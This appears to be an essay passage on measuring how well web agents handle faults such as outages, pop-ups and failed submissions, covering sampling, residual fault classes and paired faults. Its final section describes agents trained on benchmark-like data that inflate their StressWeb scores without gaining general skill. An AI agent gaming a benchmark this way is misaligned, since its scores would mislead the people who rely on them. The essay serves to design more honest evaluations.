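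For a restaurant booking, the agent handles the fault only if the site holds exactly one correct reservation and the agent tells the user so. Checking the site's records for duplicates isn't enough, as Xu's experiments show. One version of his software recorded its actions but never checked the target system after a crash. It created no duplicates, but it left unresolved all 100 actions that had taken effect just before a crash.

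A tester who draws disruptions at random from the logs can over-represent short ones relative to the number of requests they cause to fail. Suppose that in one month a site has a single one-hour outage and a hundred one-second glitches. A disruption picked at random is a glitch 99% of the time. But if people submit bookings at a steady rate, about 97% of the failed bookings occur during the outage, because it accounts for 3,600 of the 3,700 seconds of disruption. The tester should therefore draw failed requests rather than disruptions, then reproduce the whole disruption around each one.

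The tester can put outages that outlast the agent's time limit in a separate stratum, count the affected runs as failed bookings, and record whether the agent reported the failure accurately.

Site owners can carry out this plan now on their own sites. Outside researchers can inject the same faults, but they need the owner's data to learn the ratio of lost requests to lost replies.

### Faults that are on nobody's list

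Someone could object that this approach suits computer memory but not the web. Engineers can list every possible bit flip in a chip because it has a fixed number of bits, but nobody can list every way a website can go wrong. Random sampling needs such a list, and without one the weights have no clear meaning.

The objection holds for lists of faults, but a tester can sample the agent's runs instead. A company that operates a web agent has a complete list of the tasks the agent attempted last month. It can draw some at random, have reviewers look for faults in each, and sort the faults into classes. Faults that fit no other class go into a residual class. The classes then cover every fault the reviewers find, so the weights add up to 100% even though nobody listed the faults in advance.

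The records also show whether the agent handled the residual faults, which injection can't test. Suppose reviewers find 200 faults, of which 30, or 15%, fit no listed type, and experiments show the agent handles 78% of the listed types. With no information about the residual class, overall coverage could be from 66% to 81%. If the records show the agent handled 18 of the 30 residual faults, the estimate is 0.85 × 78% + 0.15 × 60% = 75%. Uncertainty about the residual class adds about 2.6 percentage points either way, because there are only 30 cases.

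The sample may also miss some fault types entirely. The Good–Turing method estimates their combined frequency by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of records. If 6 of the 200 faults are the only examples of their type, the next fault has about a 3% chance of being a new type.

Such records already give a direct estimate of coverage, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for 200 faults. But if faults occur in only 7% of tasks, collecting 200 takes about 2,900 tasks, and a new model would need another 2,900. Injection lets the tester reuse the weights for the new model, provided that model encounters a similar mix of faults, and study faults that rarely appear in the records.

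Reviewers will overlook some faults, especially silent ones such as a booking stored under the wrong date. Comparing the site's data with the user's request would catch many of these. Very rare but expensive faults, such as double payments, need separate treatment, because even thousands of randomly chosen runs may contain none.

### Several faults in one run

Two independent memory faults almost never hit the same short run of a program, but the chance of a web agent encountering two or more faults depends on the length of its run. If each action has a 0.01 probability of failure, that chance is 0.2% in a 7-action run and 13% in a 62-action run.

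Most benchmarks inject one type of fault at a time so that the cause of a failure is clear. Bai and colleagues list this single-fault design among StressWeb's limitations. A tester with only single-fault results can estimate the combined effect of two faults by multiplying the shares of successes the agent keeps under each. If an agent keeps 80% of its successes when a pop-up appears and 70% when a submission fails, it would keep 56% with both, provided the two faults don't affect each other.

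Faults will often interact. A pop-up that appears just after a failed submission may hide the error message, so the agent never learns that it should try again. An agent might also handle two faults together better than multiplying its success rates under each one predicts, for example because a slow page makes it check its booking more carefully.

Six types of fault form 15 pairs. Running 149 tasks once with every pair takes 2,235 runs per model, compared with 894 for the single faults, and does not test whether the order of the two faults matters. The tester can save effort by starting with pairs that share a cause. For example, an overloaded server slows pages and drops submissions together, so this pair will be more common than it would be if the two faults were independent. If the results for such pairs fall well below the multiplied estimate, the overloaded server should become a separate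 fault type that includes both symptoms.

### Agents trained on the benchmark

Once developers train agents on a benchmark's faults, its scores may no longer represent how those agents handle other faults. The method Bai and colleagues used to build StressWeb's websites can also produce training data that closely match the test. An agent trained on such data could learn to double-click unresponsive buttons, which would raise its StressWeb score but help little when a button's code has failed to load.

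Training on realistic faults is legitimate, and users benefit if the agent really handles them better. But general skill is hard to distinguish from familiarity with the test. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can optimise reliability scores without fixing the underlying weaknesses. They recommend benchmarks that generate new conditions with adjustable settings instead of using a fixed set of tests.

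New settings alone may not be enough, because an agent can learn a type of fault regardless of which button it affects. The tester should also exclude some entire fault types and some websites from the training data. Suppose an agent handles 95% of faults of the types it trained on and 50% of faults of the types held back. If the trained types make up 60% of real faults, and the held-back ones are a fair sample of the rest, its coverage is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%, while a benchmark containing only the trained types would give 95%.

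Testing on held-back fault types gives a rough idea of how an agent might cope with the residual class, even if the agent has had no special training. These types become less useful once developers learn what they are, so the tester has to replace them from time to time, ideally with faults that reviewers have recently found in real runs.
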